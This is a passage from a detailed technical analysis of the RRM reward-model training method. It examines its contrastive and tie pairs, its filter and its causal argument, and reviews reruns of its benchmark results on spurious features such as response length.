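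The filter keeps pairs where the model's output is far from the label, whether the model is biased or the label is wrong. In pair 10, a reward model that scores true statements above false ones might give the correct explanation of the sky a probability of 0.85. That preference is reasonable, but it is 0.35 from the target, so the filter keeps the pair and training works against the preference. The filter will also keep the unsafe pairs described above if the model rightly scores dangerous instructions below harmless text. Srivastava and colleagues use the same 0.2 threshold in their method. Liu and colleagues report no results for other thresholds or for unfiltered pairs, so it is unclear how much of RRM's effect comes from the new pairs and how much from selecting them.

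### Training settings and cost

RRM and the ordinary reward model both train for one epoch, or one pass over the data, with the AdamW optimizer, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and batches of 128 pairs. RRM gets about 18,750 updates and the ordinary model about 5,500, so comparing them also compares a longer training run with a shorter one. Giving the ordinary model more passes over its own pairs would probably not have closed the gap, since Liu and colleagues found that one epoch worked best.

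When Srivastava and colleagues trained their version of RRM with 25% more preference data, its RewardBench average rose from 82.53 to 82.76. With 50% more, the average was 82.55. These differences are close to the variation between training runs. RRM evidently didn't need more ordinary preference data, but the test doesn't show how an ordinary reward model would do with 3.4 times as many different pairs.

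Their version took 15 hours to train on eight A100 graphics processors, which they price at $300. They started with about 60,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and had about 230,000 examples for RRM after augmentation and filtering. At the same speed, training on Liu and colleagues' 2.4 million examples would take about 156 hours and cost about $3,100, compared with $900 for Liu and colleagues' 700,000 original pairs.

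This leaves out the filter, which needs a finished reward model and 4.9 million predictions from it. Assuming a prediction takes roughly a third of the computation of a training example, the whole procedure takes between six and seven times as much computation as training one ordinary reward model. That is still a small expense for a company that trains its own chat models. The text itself is free, whereas Crome's rewritten responses cost Srivastava and colleagues about another $120 in language model fees.

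### One negative or many

RRM compares two responses at a time. Contrastive learning more often sets one correct match against many wrong ones in a single softmax, a formula that turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to one. For a reward model that scores each response, with y the response written for the prompt and y₁ to y_K unrelated ones, the loss would be

loss = −log [ e^(r(x, y)) / (e^(r(x, y)) + e^(r(x, y₁)) + … + e^(r(x, y_K))) ]

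With K = 1 this is the Bradley–Terry loss. With more negatives, most of the correction goes to whichever unrelated response scores highest, so the softmax has some of the same effect as the filter during training. Suppose the right response scores 2.0, one unrelated response scores 1.5 and three others score −1. The softmax pushes the first unrelated response down with strength 0.35 and each of the others with 0.03. Four separate pairs would give 0.38 and 0.05, so the difference is modest here. The difference grows when several unrelated responses score highly at once, because the softmax divides a total push of at most 1 among them, while the pushes from separate pairs add up.

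The stronger argument for pairs is that they require less computation. A typical model that matches photographs with captions encodes each photograph and each caption once, then compares them all with simple arithmetic. A reward model has to process the prompt and the response together. Scoring 128 prompts against 128 responses therefore takes 16,384 passes through a large network, compared with 128 if each prompt is scored with only one response. Using a handful of negatives per prompt would be practical, but each one would still need its own pass.

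The softmax also doesn't push the unrelated responses toward equal scores, so ties would need a separate loss. And it doesn't suit a pairwise ranking model, which doesn't give each response its own score. Liu and colleagues chose that kind of model for its accuracy, and they don't test a version with many negatives.

### Moving the prompt instead of the response

A contrastive negative keeps the prompt but takes the response from another example. A pair can also keep both responses from one example and replace their prompt with an unrelated one. Two of the ties in the table, pairs 10 and 15, have this form. The other four ties mix responses from two different examples.

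Crome makes all its ties by replacing the prompt. The two responses in each tie share a topic and are often very similar, so the tie targets the differences that decided the original preference. Mixed ties such as pair 12, which combines an explanation of light scattering with a dog's name, instead cover the differences between kinds of task.

Replacing the prompt can't produce a contrastive negative, because neither response fits the new prompt. Ties made this way would teach a model to score two irrelevant answers equally, but not to prefer a relevant answer to an irrelevant one. A model trained only on ties could satisfy them by giving every response the same score, which the original pairs prevent. RRM avoids the problem by using both contrastive pairs and ties, although Liu and colleagues found that leaving out the ties made little difference to the resulting policies.

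Liu and colleagues' plans for future work include choosing partners with matching spurious features instead of random ones. For example, a long answer about eggs might be paired with an equally long answer about the sky, so length couldn't help the model choose between them. But someone would have to name the features to match, which RRM otherwise doesn't require.

### Code and models

Liu and colleagues promised to release their code when the paper came out. The paper includes a short Python sketch that performs the two shuffles and writes out four of the 14 new pairs. RLHFlow, an open project, assembled the original data, which are public. It also publishes training code for several other reward models, including one based on ODIN, a method that separates length from quality.

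The published description of RRM is detailed enough to work from. Srivastava and colleagues trained RRM versions of three open models, Gemma-2-9B-IT, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, each as both a pairwise ranking model and a Bradley–Terry model, so the method doesn't depend on the pairwise design that Liu and colleagues used.

The abbreviation RRM can mislead anyone looking for a finished model, because RRM-7B and RRM-32B come from *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), a different method in which the model reasons before it judges. That method trains on about 420,000 preference pairs, many of which contain a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question.

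## Why should unrelated negatives weaken spurious features?

Liu and colleagues illustrate their argument with computing abbreviations. In one training example, the question is what RAM stands for. The chosen response is "Random Access Memory" in bold type, and the rejected response is "Royal Air Maroc" in plain type. Examples about CPU and GPU follow the same pattern, so a reward model can get all three pairs right by always scoring the bold response higher. A model that does this fails on a prompt about TPU, where the right answer, "Tensor Processing Unit", is plain and the wrong one, "Thermoplastic polyurethane", is bold.

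Moving responses between prompts makes bold type a worse guide to which response is preferred. Of the eight contrastive negatives under the RAM prompt, two prefer a bold response to a plain one, two prefer a plain response to a bold one, and four have two bold or two plain responses. With the original pair included, bold wins three of the five pairs in which the responses differ in type. Four of the six tie pairs also match a bold response with a plain one and prefer them equally. A reward model that always picks bold will do badly on these pairs, so training should push it towards something else, such as whether the response answers the question. Liu and colleagues turn this intuition into a causal argument, but it proves less than they claim.

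### The causal argument

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The graph for a preference pair contains these:

- X is the prompt, and Y₁ and Y₂ are the two responses.
- S is the contextual signal, a number for how much better one response meets the prompt's needs than the other.
- A is the artifact, a number that depends on the two responses alone, such as their difference in length.
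- C is the label, which is 1 if Y₁ wins and 0 if Y₂ wins.

The prompt and the responses determine S, the responses alone determine the artifact A, and S affects the label C. It is an open question whether A also affects C, but on this account a good reward model should behave as if it does not.

The argument assumes that S and A together contain everything about the prompt and responses that affects the label. It also assumes faithfulness, meaning that two variables are independent only when the arrows in the graph require it.

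Proposition 3.1 states that ordinary training cannot always determine whether the arrow from A to C exists. The proof uses an extreme case in which A changes exactly in step with S. Suppose both equal 1 when the first response is better and −1 when it is worse. Then P(C = 1) = σ(2S) and P(C = 1) = σ(S + A) give identical predictions for every pair, although the artifact has no effect in the first formula and half the total effect in the second. The abbreviation example is such a case because bold type and correctness always occur together in its training pairs.

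If the arrow doesn't exist, the artifact gives no further information about the label once the two responses are fixed, and none once S is fixed. Liu and colleagues use the first independence condition to justify keeping two responses and changing the prompt, and the second to justify keeping an on-topic response as the winner while varying the unrelated loser. These two operations produce the contrastive negatives and the ties.

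Proposition 3.2 states that if a reward model trains on the original pairs and all the added ones, the graph has no arrow from A to C. The proof is by contradiction. An arrow would violate the two independence conditions, which the added pairs satisfy by construction.

### Problems with the two propositions

Proposition 3.1 is true, but its proof relies on a perfect correlation that real preference data don't have. For example, the longer response wins only about 60% of RRM's original pairs. If S and A were both measured, an ordinary regression on enough pairs could separate their effects. The proof also writes A as a function of the prompt, which contradicts A's definition.

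A more serious problem is that nobody measures S. The formal definition allows S to be any function of the prompt and the two responses, including length. If the label depends on 2S + A, we can define a new contextual signal S′ = 2S + A, and the label then depends on S′ alone. This removes the arrow from A to C without changing the data. Only the verbal description of S, as how well a response meets the prompt's needs, rules this out.

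The added pairs partly fill this gap. Their labels imply that an on-topic response has a better contextual signal than an unrelated one, and that two unrelated responses are equally bad. They don't determine how S should compare two on-topic responses, the comparison the reward model is usually needed for.

The first independence condition also holds trivially for features such as length. Once the two responses are fixed, their difference in length can't vary, so it is independent of the label whether or not the arrow exists. This also conflicts with the faithfulness assumption, because A and C could be joined by an arrow and still be independent given the responses. The second condition can fail, since it requires that the artifact not predict the label among pairs with the same S.

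Proposition 3.2 has a different problem. Its proof covers only the added pairs. Their labels depend only on which prompt each response came from, so the artifact has no influence on them. But the original pairs are still in the training data with their original labels. If annotators preferred the longer of two equally good answers, the data still contain that preference, and the arrow from A to C still describes how the original labels arose.

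Even if the proposition held for the whole dataset, it would apply only to the label, C, since the graph has no variable for the trained network's output. A network can still learn a feature that correlates with the labels by accident and has no causal effect on them. The proposition also covers the full set of added pairs, whereas RRM trains on a filtered set chosen by the first reward model's errors. That selection creates new correlations between artifacts and labels, as the reversal of the length preference showed.

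These problems also weaken Liu and colleagues' claim that their method is equivalent to AlpacaEval 2's length correction and has the advantage of covering unobserved features too. The length correction sets a separate length term to zero, but RRM has no such term, so how much a trained model still relies on length has to be measured.

Srivastava and colleagues also start from a causal graph. In 2025 they described their method, Crome, as "grounded in" an explicit causal model. In the version published in 2026, they changed this to "inspired by" and noted that the model is conceptual. The later wording is also a fairer description of the graph's role in RRM, since the graph suggests which pairs to add but doesn't guarantee what a network will learn from them.

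### What contrastive negatives reward

The calculation behind noise-contrastive estimation gives the effect of contrastive negatives without a causal graph. Noise-contrastive estimation learns a probability distribution by training a model to distinguish real samples from noise.

Let p(y | x) be the probability of response y among the responses to prompt x, and p(y) its probability in the pool of responses to all prompts. A contrastive pair has one response from each distribution. Given two responses in random order, there are two possibilities. Either y₁ came from the prompt and y₂ from the pool, with probability proportional to p(y₁ | x) p(y₂), or the reverse, with probability proportional to p(y₂ | x) p(y₁). The probability that y₁ is the on-topic response is therefore

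p(y₁ | x) p(y₂) / [p(y₁ | x) p(y₂) + p(y₂ | x) p(y₁)]

Dividing the top and bottom by the first product turns this into

σ(log[p(y₁ | x) / p(y₁)] − log[p(y₂ | x) / p(y₂)])

This has the form of the Bradley–Terry model, so the scores that minimize the loss are

r(x, y) = log[p(y | x) / p(y)] + c(x)

where c(x) is any function of the prompt, since it cancels between the two responses. A pairwise ranking model has no separate scores, but its best probability is the same.

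A feature drops out of this formula if it is equally common whatever the prompt and unrelated to the rest of the response. For example, if half the responses to every prompt use bold text, a factor of 0.5 appears in both p(y | x) and p(y) and cancels. The method's main attraction is that it doesn't require a list of such features.

The cancellation, like the balance of the added pairs, depends on letting rejected responses win. If only chosen responses could win, a feature found in 60% of chosen responses and 40% of rejected ones, and therefore in 50% of the pool, would add log(0.6/0.5) − log(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.41 points.

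Features that are more common with certain kinds of prompt may not cancel. They still do if the rest of the response already makes the prompt clear, because the feature then adds no information about it. But suppose a response says only "42", and half of such responses answer mathematics questions. If 80% of the mathematics answers and 20% of the others put the number in a box, then 50% of all these responses have a box. On a mathematics question, the best score gives the boxed version log(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.47 and the plain version log(0.2/0.5) ≈ −0.92. The box raises the score by 1.39, although it doesn't make the answer more correct. The wider definition of spurious features from Srivastava and colleagues covers this kind of feature, but RRM's doesn't.

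By Bayes' rule, p(y | x) / p(y) equals p(x | y) / p(x), so the score measures how much easier the response makes it to guess the prompt. With 700,000 equally common prompts, a response that fits only one of them scores log 700,000 ≈ 13.5. A response that fits 1,000 of them equally well, as "Until it's done" might, scores log 700 ≈ 6.6.

A response can be easy to match to its prompt and still be a bad answer. "Boil an egg for forty minutes" is as easy to match as a correct answer that mentions eggs, so the two can get the same score. An answer that repeats the question may even score higher than a better one that doesn't. The model learns relevance from the contrastive negatives, but it still has to learn from the original pairs which of two relevant answers is better, and those pairs also contain the spurious correlations.

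### A worked example

An invented example shows how much the negatives and ties can change a feature's weight. Suppose a feature, such as bold type, occurs in 60% of chosen responses and 40% of rejected ones, independently of everything else. Only the chosen response has it in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of original pairs, and only the rejected response has it in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. When just one response has the feature, it is the chosen one 0.36/0.52 ≈ 69% of the time. A reward model trained on these pairs gives the feature a weight of ln(0.36/0.16) ≈ 0.81 points.

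The eight contrastive negatives have no such bias. For each original pair, an average of two negatives have the feature only in the winner and two only in the loser. When these are pooled with the original pair, the response with the feature wins 2.36 times out of 4.52, or about 52%. For a model that can't detect the topic, the best weight on the feature falls to ln(2.36/2.16) ≈ 0.09.

A model that detects the topic can do better on the negatives without changing the feature's weight. Suppose it gives every on-topic response a bonus of b points, plus w points if the response has the feature. In a contrastive negative, the right response then leads by b, b + w or b − w. As b grows, the loss on all eight negatives approaches zero whatever the value of w. The bonus cancels in the original pairs, where both responses are on topic, so those pairs alone determine w, which returns to 0.81.

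The percentage of wins can therefore be misleading. A dataset in which the feature wins 52% of the time looks almost balanced, but a model trained on it can rely on the feature as much as before.

Tie pairs are harder to satisfy this way. Neither response gets the topic bonus, so any difference in score must come from the feature. On average, 3.04 of the six ties per original pair have the feature on one side only, and each has a target of 0.5. If the model adds the same w to every response with the feature, its best compromise satisfies

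σ(w) = (0.36 + 3.04 × 0.5) / (0.52 + 3.04) ≈ 0.53

which gives w ≈ 0.11. The feature still counts for something, because the original pairs favour it, but its weight falls by about 86%.

| Training pairs | What the model can use | Weight of the feature in on-topic answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Feature | 0.81 |
| Original and negatives | Feature | 0.09 |
| Original and negatives | Topic plus feature | 0.81 |
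| Original, negatives and ties | Topic plus feature | 0.11 |
| Original, negatives and ties | Topic, and feature only if on topic | 0.81 |

The ties would reduce the weight from 0.81 to 0.11 even if the feature were correct grammar instead of bold type, because the calculation doesn't depend on the feature being spurious. Liu and colleagues assume that the preference label should depend only on signals related to the prompt, so in their graph even grammar and safety count as artifacts to the extent that they depend only on the responses.

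### Features that count only in on-topic answers

The last row of the table describes how a reward model could satisfy tie training and still be biased. Liu and colleagues start from the idea that when two responses are unrelated to the prompt, a reward model's preference between them shows how biased it is towards artifacts. Tie training pushes that preference to 50%. But this removes the bias from on-topic answers only if the spurious feature adds the same amount to the score of on-topic and unrelated responses.

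A model could instead learn to reward bold type only when the response is on topic. This rule adds 0.81 points for bold type in an on-topic response and nothing for bold type in an unrelated one. It fits the original pairs as well as the ordinary model does, gives tied responses equal scores, and relies on the topic bonus to score the negatives lower. Of the models in the table, it has the lowest loss on the full set of pairs.

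The abbreviation example has the same loophole. "Royal Air Maroc" is wrong but has the right initials for RAM, as do the rejected responses for CPU and GPU, "Central Policy Unit" and "Ground power unit". A model can therefore get every contrastive negative right by matching initials, score tied responses equally because neither matches, and prefer the bold response when both match. This rule fits all 15 pairs under each prompt. On the TPU question, both answers have the right initials, so the rule picks the bold one, "Thermoplastic polyurethane", which is the mistake the added pairs should prevent. A model that scores responses by what the abbreviations mean in computing fits the training pairs equally well.

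Srivastava and colleagues write that their own ties train the model to follow this conditional rule. Their example is a reward model that has wrongly learned to reward bullet points. In an appendix, they say the tie labels train the model to reward bullet points only when the content is relevant to the query. Elsewhere in the paper, they say the same ties make the model invariant to spurious attributes. These are different outcomes, since an invariant model wouldn't reward bullet points in relevant answers either.

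Their theoretical analysis also allows the conditional rule, because the learned reward can contain products of causal and spurious attributes, such as relevance multiplied by bullet points. They prove that training can recover the true reward, in which these products have no weight. But the theorem assumes idealised rewrites that change one causal attribute at a time, and it gives no such result for ties.

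The conditional rule would do little to prevent reward hacking. A policy trained from a chat model nearly always stays on topic, so a bonus for bold type in on-topic answers applies to almost everything it writes. The policy would gain as much from adding bold type as under an ordinary reward model.

Learning this conditional rule lowers the loss, but whether a network learns it depends on how easily it can. In the worked example, the rule lowers the total loss by 0.034 per original pair compared with the best model that adds topic and feature separately. An ordinary reward model lowers its loss by 0.039 per pair by learning the feature, so most of the original incentive remains.

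However, a conditional feature is more complicated than an unconditional one. Hong and colleagues showed that a pair moves the projection head's weights along the difference between the two hidden states. If one component of the hidden state records bold type in the same way for every prompt, ties reduce its weight everywhere, including in on-topic answers. To use the loophole, the network needs a component that records bold type only when the response fits the prompt. A transformer can compute this because it processes the prompt and response together, but it may not learn to do so in a single pass over the data. A pairwise ranking model has even more freedom, since it can apply one rule when both responses are on topic and another when neither is.

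The best case for the method therefore depends on how networks generalise. If a network already has general-purpose components for length or layout, it may be easier for training to reduce their weight for all responses than to build separate components for on-topic answers. This is plausible and would explain an improvement on ordinary pairs, but it doesn't follow from either proposition.

### What the filter changes

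The filter could make contrastive negatives more effective against a spurious feature, because it removes many of the pairs that the topic alone settles. Suppose the first reward model in the worked example gives on-topic responses a bonus of only 1 point, along with 0.81 for the feature. It treats the negatives as follows:

- If only the on-topic response has the feature, the gap is 1.81 and the predicted probability is 0.86, so the filter drops the pair.
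- If both or neither have it, the gap is 1 and the probability is 0.73, so the filter keeps the pair.
- If only the unrelated response has it, the gap is 0.19 and the probability is 0.55, so the filter keeps the pair.

The feature therefore points to the wrong response in every remaining negative where it could influence the choice. The next table shows the best weight for the feature in the second reward model at different values of that model's topic bonus. It leaves out the ties and assumes that the filter checks all eight negatives, not a random half.

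| Topic bonus in the second model | Feature weight, all negatives | Feature weight, filtered negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | −1.79 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| No limit | 0.81 | 0.81 |

With a topic bonus of 3 points, the model picks the on-topic response with 95% probability when the feature is the same in both responses. At that point the filter reduces the weight from 0.32 to 0.02. By 5 points, or 99%, the filter makes little difference because even the harder negatives have become easy. The negatives therefore weaken the feature mainly before the model can reliably pick the on-topic response, and training for only one epoch may help by stopping before it does so almost every time.

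The filter has this one-sided effect only if the first model's topic bonus lies between about 0.6 and 2.2 points. Below that range, the filter keeps all the negatives. Above it, the topic bonus is large enough to decide even the pairs in which the feature favours the unrelated response, so the filter drops all the negatives. Real topic bonuses vary from pair to pair. For a question about eggs, an answer about boiling potatoes is harder to reject than an answer about tax law, so the filter should keep more of the pairs with similar topics.

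The filter can work against the method by dropping ties that would weaken a spurious feature. In the worked example, the feature gives one response in a tie a probability of 0.69. This is 0.19 from the target of 0.5, just below the threshold of 0.2, so the filter would drop every tie that reduced the feature's weight to 0.11. The filter would keep the ties for a slightly stronger feature, found in 61% of chosen responses and 39% of rejected ones, because that feature gives a probability of 0.71. It would also keep ties in which two weaker features favour the same response. If one response is both bold and long and the other is neither, and each feature is worth 0.81 points, the probability is 0.83.

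Filtered ties should therefore do most to correct strong biases and combinations of weaker ones. They can miss a single feature worth slightly less than 0.85 points, even though it decides about 70% of comparisons between otherwise equal answers.

The filter also can't correct a model that rewards the feature only in on-topic answers. If the first model already does this, it scores two unrelated responses equally, and the filter drops the tied pair. To expose the conditional rule, the training data would need pairs of on-topic answers that are equally good but differ in the feature, and moving responses between prompts doesn't produce any.

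## Does the method reduce reliance on spurious features in experiments?

We can't tell from theory alone whether a network will learn to ignore a spurious feature in every response or only in unrelated ones, so we need experiments. Liu et al., Srivastava et al. and Mao et al. have each compared RRM with an ordinary reward model. RRM had higher average accuracy in every comparison, but only a few of the experiments measure how much the reward model relies on a spurious feature.

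### Accuracy in the original study

Liu and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from Gemma-2-9b-it, then repeated the comparison with the smaller Gemma-2-2b-it. These are the models' RewardBench accuracies, in percent.

| Base model | Reward model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | Ordinary | 97.77 | 51.54 | 78.54 | 94.58 | 80.61 |
| 9B | RRM | 96.51 | 65.57 | 83.90 | 90.62 | 84.15 |
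| 2B | Ordinary | 96.49 | 42.54 | 72.70 | 72.30 | 71.01 |
| 2B | RRM | 97.21 | 49.01 | 72.71 | 70.08 | 72.25 |

With the 9B model, the average rose by 3.54 points. The average gives the four categories equal weight, so the 14-point gain on Chat Hard accounts for 3.51 of those points. The changes in the other three categories, including a drop of about four points on Reasoning, almost cancel out. Chat Hard has 456 pairs, so RRM got about 64 more of them right than an ordinary model, which was barely better than chance on them.

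The 2B model gained only 1.24 points on average, again mostly from Chat Hard, where RRM was still slightly below chance.

Contrastive negatives could raise Chat Hard accuracy without weakening any spurious feature. In some Chat Hard pairs, the losing response answers a different but similar prompt, which makes these pairs a harder version of the contrastive pairs in RRM's training data. A reward model could do better on them by checking more carefully whether a response fits the prompt, while still giving long answers the same bonus. The RewardBench results are therefore stronger evidence for RRM's increased use of the prompt than for reduced use of length or formatting.

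### Shorter answers from the policies

The choice of reward model does affect the length of the policies' responses. Liu and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of 8 or 64 responses from Gemma-2-9b-it, and to label pairs for DPO training. Each cell in the table gives the result for the ordinary reward model first, then for RRM. Win rates are percentages on AlpacaEval 2, and lengths are average character counts.

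| Policy | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8, 9B reward model | 36.87 → 47.68 | 50.14 → 53.19 | 3,072 → 1,770 |
| Best of 64, 9B reward model | 40.52 → 62.82 | 57.62 → 63.03 | 2,992 → 1,770 |
| DPO, 9B reward model | 33.46 → 52.49 | 41.07 → 43.31 | 2,416 → 1,723 |
| Best of 8, 2B reward model | 44.21 → 54.37 | 45.83 → 47.19 | 2,264 → 1,749 |
| Best of 64, 2B reward model | 47.32 → 60.42 | 52.23 → 56.50 | 2,316 → 1,870 |

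When the 9B reward models picked from 64 candidate responses, RRM's picks were 41% shorter than the ordinary model's. AlpacaEval 2's length correction lowered the win rate of the ordinary model's picks by 17 points and that of RRM's picks by 0.2 points. Both reward models scored responses from the same policy, so the difference in length comes from how they score responses.

The raw win rates rose too, by 1.4 to 5.4 points. The uncorrected judge tends to favour longer answers, so the raw win rates should have fallen if RRM had simply preferred short answers, whatever their quality. The length-controlled win rates rose much more, by 10 to 22 points. An imperfect length correction could account for some of that gain, since earlier work found that length instructions alone could move one model's controlled win rate by about six points, but an effect of that size wouldn't explain all of it.

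Going from 8 to 64 candidates raised RRM's length-controlled win rate by 15 points and the ordinary model's by less than four, so RRM evidently made better use of the larger pool. The responses the ordinary model chose didn't get longer as the pool grew, though we would expect them to if it mainly rewarded length. It is probably biased towards some kind of long answer, perhaps one with many headings and lists, rather than towards length itself.

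It is also unclear whether RRM is neutral about length. Liu and colleagues don't report the average length of Gemma's responses before selection, so we can't tell whether the responses RRM selects are longer or shorter than average. After filtering, RRM's training data slightly favour shorter responses, so the model may have learned a mild preference for them.

On MT-Bench, the DPO policy trained with RRM scored 8.31 out of 10, compared with 7.27 for the one trained with the ordinary reward model. The score rose more in the second turn of the conversation (from 6.33 to 7.87) than in the first (from 8.02 to 8.70). MT-Bench does not adjust scores for length, so the RRM policy's shorter answers scored higher without any such correction.

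### Leaving out the ties

Liu and colleagues also trained a version of RRM without tie pairs and used it to label data for another DPO policy.

| Reward model | MT-Bench, first turn | MT-Bench, second turn | MT-Bench, overall | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | 8.70 | 7.87 | 8.31 | 52.49 | 43.31 | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties | 8.65 | 8.21 | 8.44 | 51.73 | 43.24 | 1,722 |

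The differences are tiny, and the overall MT-Bench score is higher without the ties. Liu and colleagues conclude from the first-turn MT-Bench score and AlpacaEval 2 that the ties help slightly. They don't report how much the scores vary between training runs. When Mao and colleagues ran a similar comparison with three random seeds, the standard deviation of the length-controlled win rate was between 0.6 and 1.6 points, so a difference of 0.76 points could easily be chance.

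This is surprising because, in the worked example above, contrastive negatives stopped affecting a feature once the model could reliably recognise the topic, and only ties reduced the feature's weight. Here the negatives alone produced answers just as short. The filter may explain this, since the negatives it keeps train the model against length for as long as they remain difficult for the model. Or the network's representation of length may be general enough that any pressure on it carries over to on-topic answers. Separating these explanations would require training on unfiltered negatives, which Liu and colleagues didn't do.

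The ablation covers only DPO policies. It doesn't show whether RRM needs the ties to resist features other than length.

### Planted features

The most direct evidence comes from two tests in which Liu and colleagues planted a spurious feature. In the first, they added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the chosen responses in the training data and to none of the rejected ones. They then trained an ordinary reward model and RRM on the altered data.

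To see whether the reward models had picked up the feature, they sampled 8 or 64 responses from Gemma-2-9b-it for each AlpacaEval 2 prompt. They added the same prefix to each response at random, with a probability of 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%, and let each reward model pick the best one. Because chance decided which responses got the prefix, it had nothing to do with their quality. A reward model that ignores the prefix should pick prefixed responses about as often as they occur. A model that always prefers the prefix picks one whenever there is at least one in the pool, which has a probability of 1 − (1 − p)^N. These are the two extremes:

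| Rate of prefix | Picks with prefix if the model ignores it | If it always prefers it, N = 8 | If it always prefers it, N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 34% | 96% |
| 10% | 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 83% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.6% | almost 100% |

With 64 candidates and a 5% rate, the two extremes are 91 percentage points apart, so even a moderate preference for the prefix should be visible. Liu and colleagues plot the share of picks with the prefix and conclude that RRM is more robust to it than the ordinary model at both pool sizes. They don't give a figure for the difference in the text, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

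The second test used two features at once. Liu and colleagues put 10% of the chosen responses entirely in bold type and then, independently, added an emoji to the end of 10%. At the selection stage they added only the emoji, at the same four rates, and RRM was again more robust. The method can therefore reduce reliance on one feature when another is present in the training data. The test didn't measure what happened to the preference for bold type, because bold type wasn't added to any of the candidates.

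The argument for ties has a loophole, because a reward model could learn to ignore a feature in unrelated responses but keep rewarding it in on-topic ones. All the candidates in these tests answer the prompt, so if RRM had learned that rule, it would have picked prefixed answers about as often as the ordinary model did. RRM was more robust, so at least some of what it learned from unrelated responses must have carried over to relevant ones.

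Extra training is also an unlikely explanation for this result. In the altered data, when only one response in an original pair has the prefix, that response is almost always the chosen one. More training on such pairs would push the ordinary model further toward rewarding the prefix.

Still, these features suit the method unusually well. The prefix is a fixed string that Liu and colleagues added without regard to the prompt, and it is a near-perfect clue when present. In the simple model from the worked example, where the topic bonus can grow without limit, the original pairs and contrastive negatives would set no upper limit on the prefix's weight. Ties do set one. On average, 0.58 of the six ties per original pair have the prefix on one side only. RRM checks half the ties, and its filter would keep all of the checked ones with a single prefix if the first reward model strongly favoured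 it. The best weight then satisfies

σ(w) = (0.10 + 0.29 × 0.5) / (0.10 + 0.29) ≈ 0.63

or w ≈ 0.52. A feature with no upper limit on its weight is now worth half a point. The calculation suggests that ties could matter much more here than they did for length, so the planted tests would have been a good place to repeat the ablation.

Real spurious features, such as length, are usually weaker clues than planted ones, and the filter can miss ties that expose a moderate preference. Other spurious features depend on the type of prompt. For example, training with contrastive negatives can reward boxed answers to mathematics questions. A planted test could cover this case by adding boxes only to the chosen answers on mathematics questions, but neither published test does anything similar.

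*Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes RRM as a way to remove unknown spurious features. The tests with a planted prefix and emoji partly support this, since RRM doesn't require specifying either one. But two short strings and length are a small sample of the features a reward model might use.

### Reruns by other researchers

Srivastava et al. and Mao et al. both trained RRM as a baseline for their own methods, so they had no reason to overstate its performance, although they may have put less effort into tuning it. In the table below, the UltraFeedback rows come from Srivastava et al. and the rest from Mao et al., who report whole percentages. The RLHFlow rows use 300,000 pairs drawn at random from the 700,000 in the original study. Each cell shows RewardBench accuracy for the ordinary reward model, then for RRM.

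| Training data | Base model | Average | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Gemma-2-9B-IT, pairwise | 81.22 → 82.54 | 63.64 → 71.05 | 77.48 → 74.70 | 85.88 → 87.27 |
| UltraFeedback | Gemma-2-9B-IT, Bradley–Terry | 79.14 → 83.46 | 58.85 → 69.15 | 69.30 → 73.13 | 91.17 → 94.35 |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-7B, pairwise | 78.18 → 82.04 | 52.85 → 64.80 | 73.99 → 75.27 | 88.68 → 90.86 |
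| UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-7B, Bradley–Terry | 72.73 → 78.20 | 46.27 → 59.65 | 68.04 → 72.43 | 79.39 → 82.66 |
| UltraFeedback | Gemma-2-2B, pairwise | 53.75 → 66.23 | 33.33 → 43.75 | 42.03 → 47.64 | 46.74 → 79.38 |
| UltraFeedback | Gemma-2-2B, Bradley–Terry | 65.52 → 66.95 | 38.27 → 49.34 | 50.20 → 50.07 | 79.34 → 73.42 |
| RLHFlow subset | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 72 → 77 | 50 → 56 | 67 → 75 | 78 → 82 |
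| RLHFlow subset | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 66 → 70 | 49 → 52 | 60 → 65 | 69 → 70 |
| SHP | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 63 → 67 | 39 → 45 | 46 → 54 | 75 → 77 |
| SHP | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 55 → 58 | 33 → 37 | 45 → 48 | 59 → 58 |

RRM has the higher average and the higher Chat Hard score in all ten rows, as in both original comparisons. Most average gains are between one and six points. Srivastava and colleagues trained the Gemma-2-9B-IT models three times each and their other models once. The 1.32-point gain for the pairwise Gemma version is a little over twice the ordinary model's standard deviation of 0.56, and the 4.32-point gain for the Bradley–Terry version is more than six times its standard deviation of 0.68. Mao and colleagues also used three seeds, and their gains on the RLHFlow data are larger than the standard deviations of one to three points. The three-point gain for Mistral on SHP is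 less certain, because the ordinary model's average varied by four points.

The other categories are less consistent. Safety fell by 2.78 points for the pairwise Gemma-2-9B-IT model, although the original study found a gain of more than five points with the same base model. Reasoning fell in two of the reruns but rose in the other eight, so the loss in the original study doesn't seem to generalize.

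These reward models don't all use exactly the same method. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026), which reproduces RRM on its own data, notes that adapting the ties to Bradley–Terry training "required a non-trivial modification". Research groups may have handled this step differently.

Mao and colleagues also tested policies, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct as both the policy and the base of a reward model trained on SHP. Replacing the ordinary reward model with RRM in DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 30.5% to 39.5% and the raw win rate from 38.8% to 40.9%. MT-Bench scores rose from 7.83 to 8.35 in the first turn and from 6.51 to 7.46 in the second. These results agree well with the original study, which also found a larger gain in the second turn.

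Best-of-N did less well. With 32 candidates, the length-controlled win rate rose from 35.8% to 41.1%, but the raw win rate barely changed, from 45.1% to 44.9%. With four candidates, the length-controlled rate rose by 2.1 points, about as much as it varied between seeds, and the raw rate fell from 42.5% to 38.4%. The original study found gains on both measures, but it used larger pools and a different policy.

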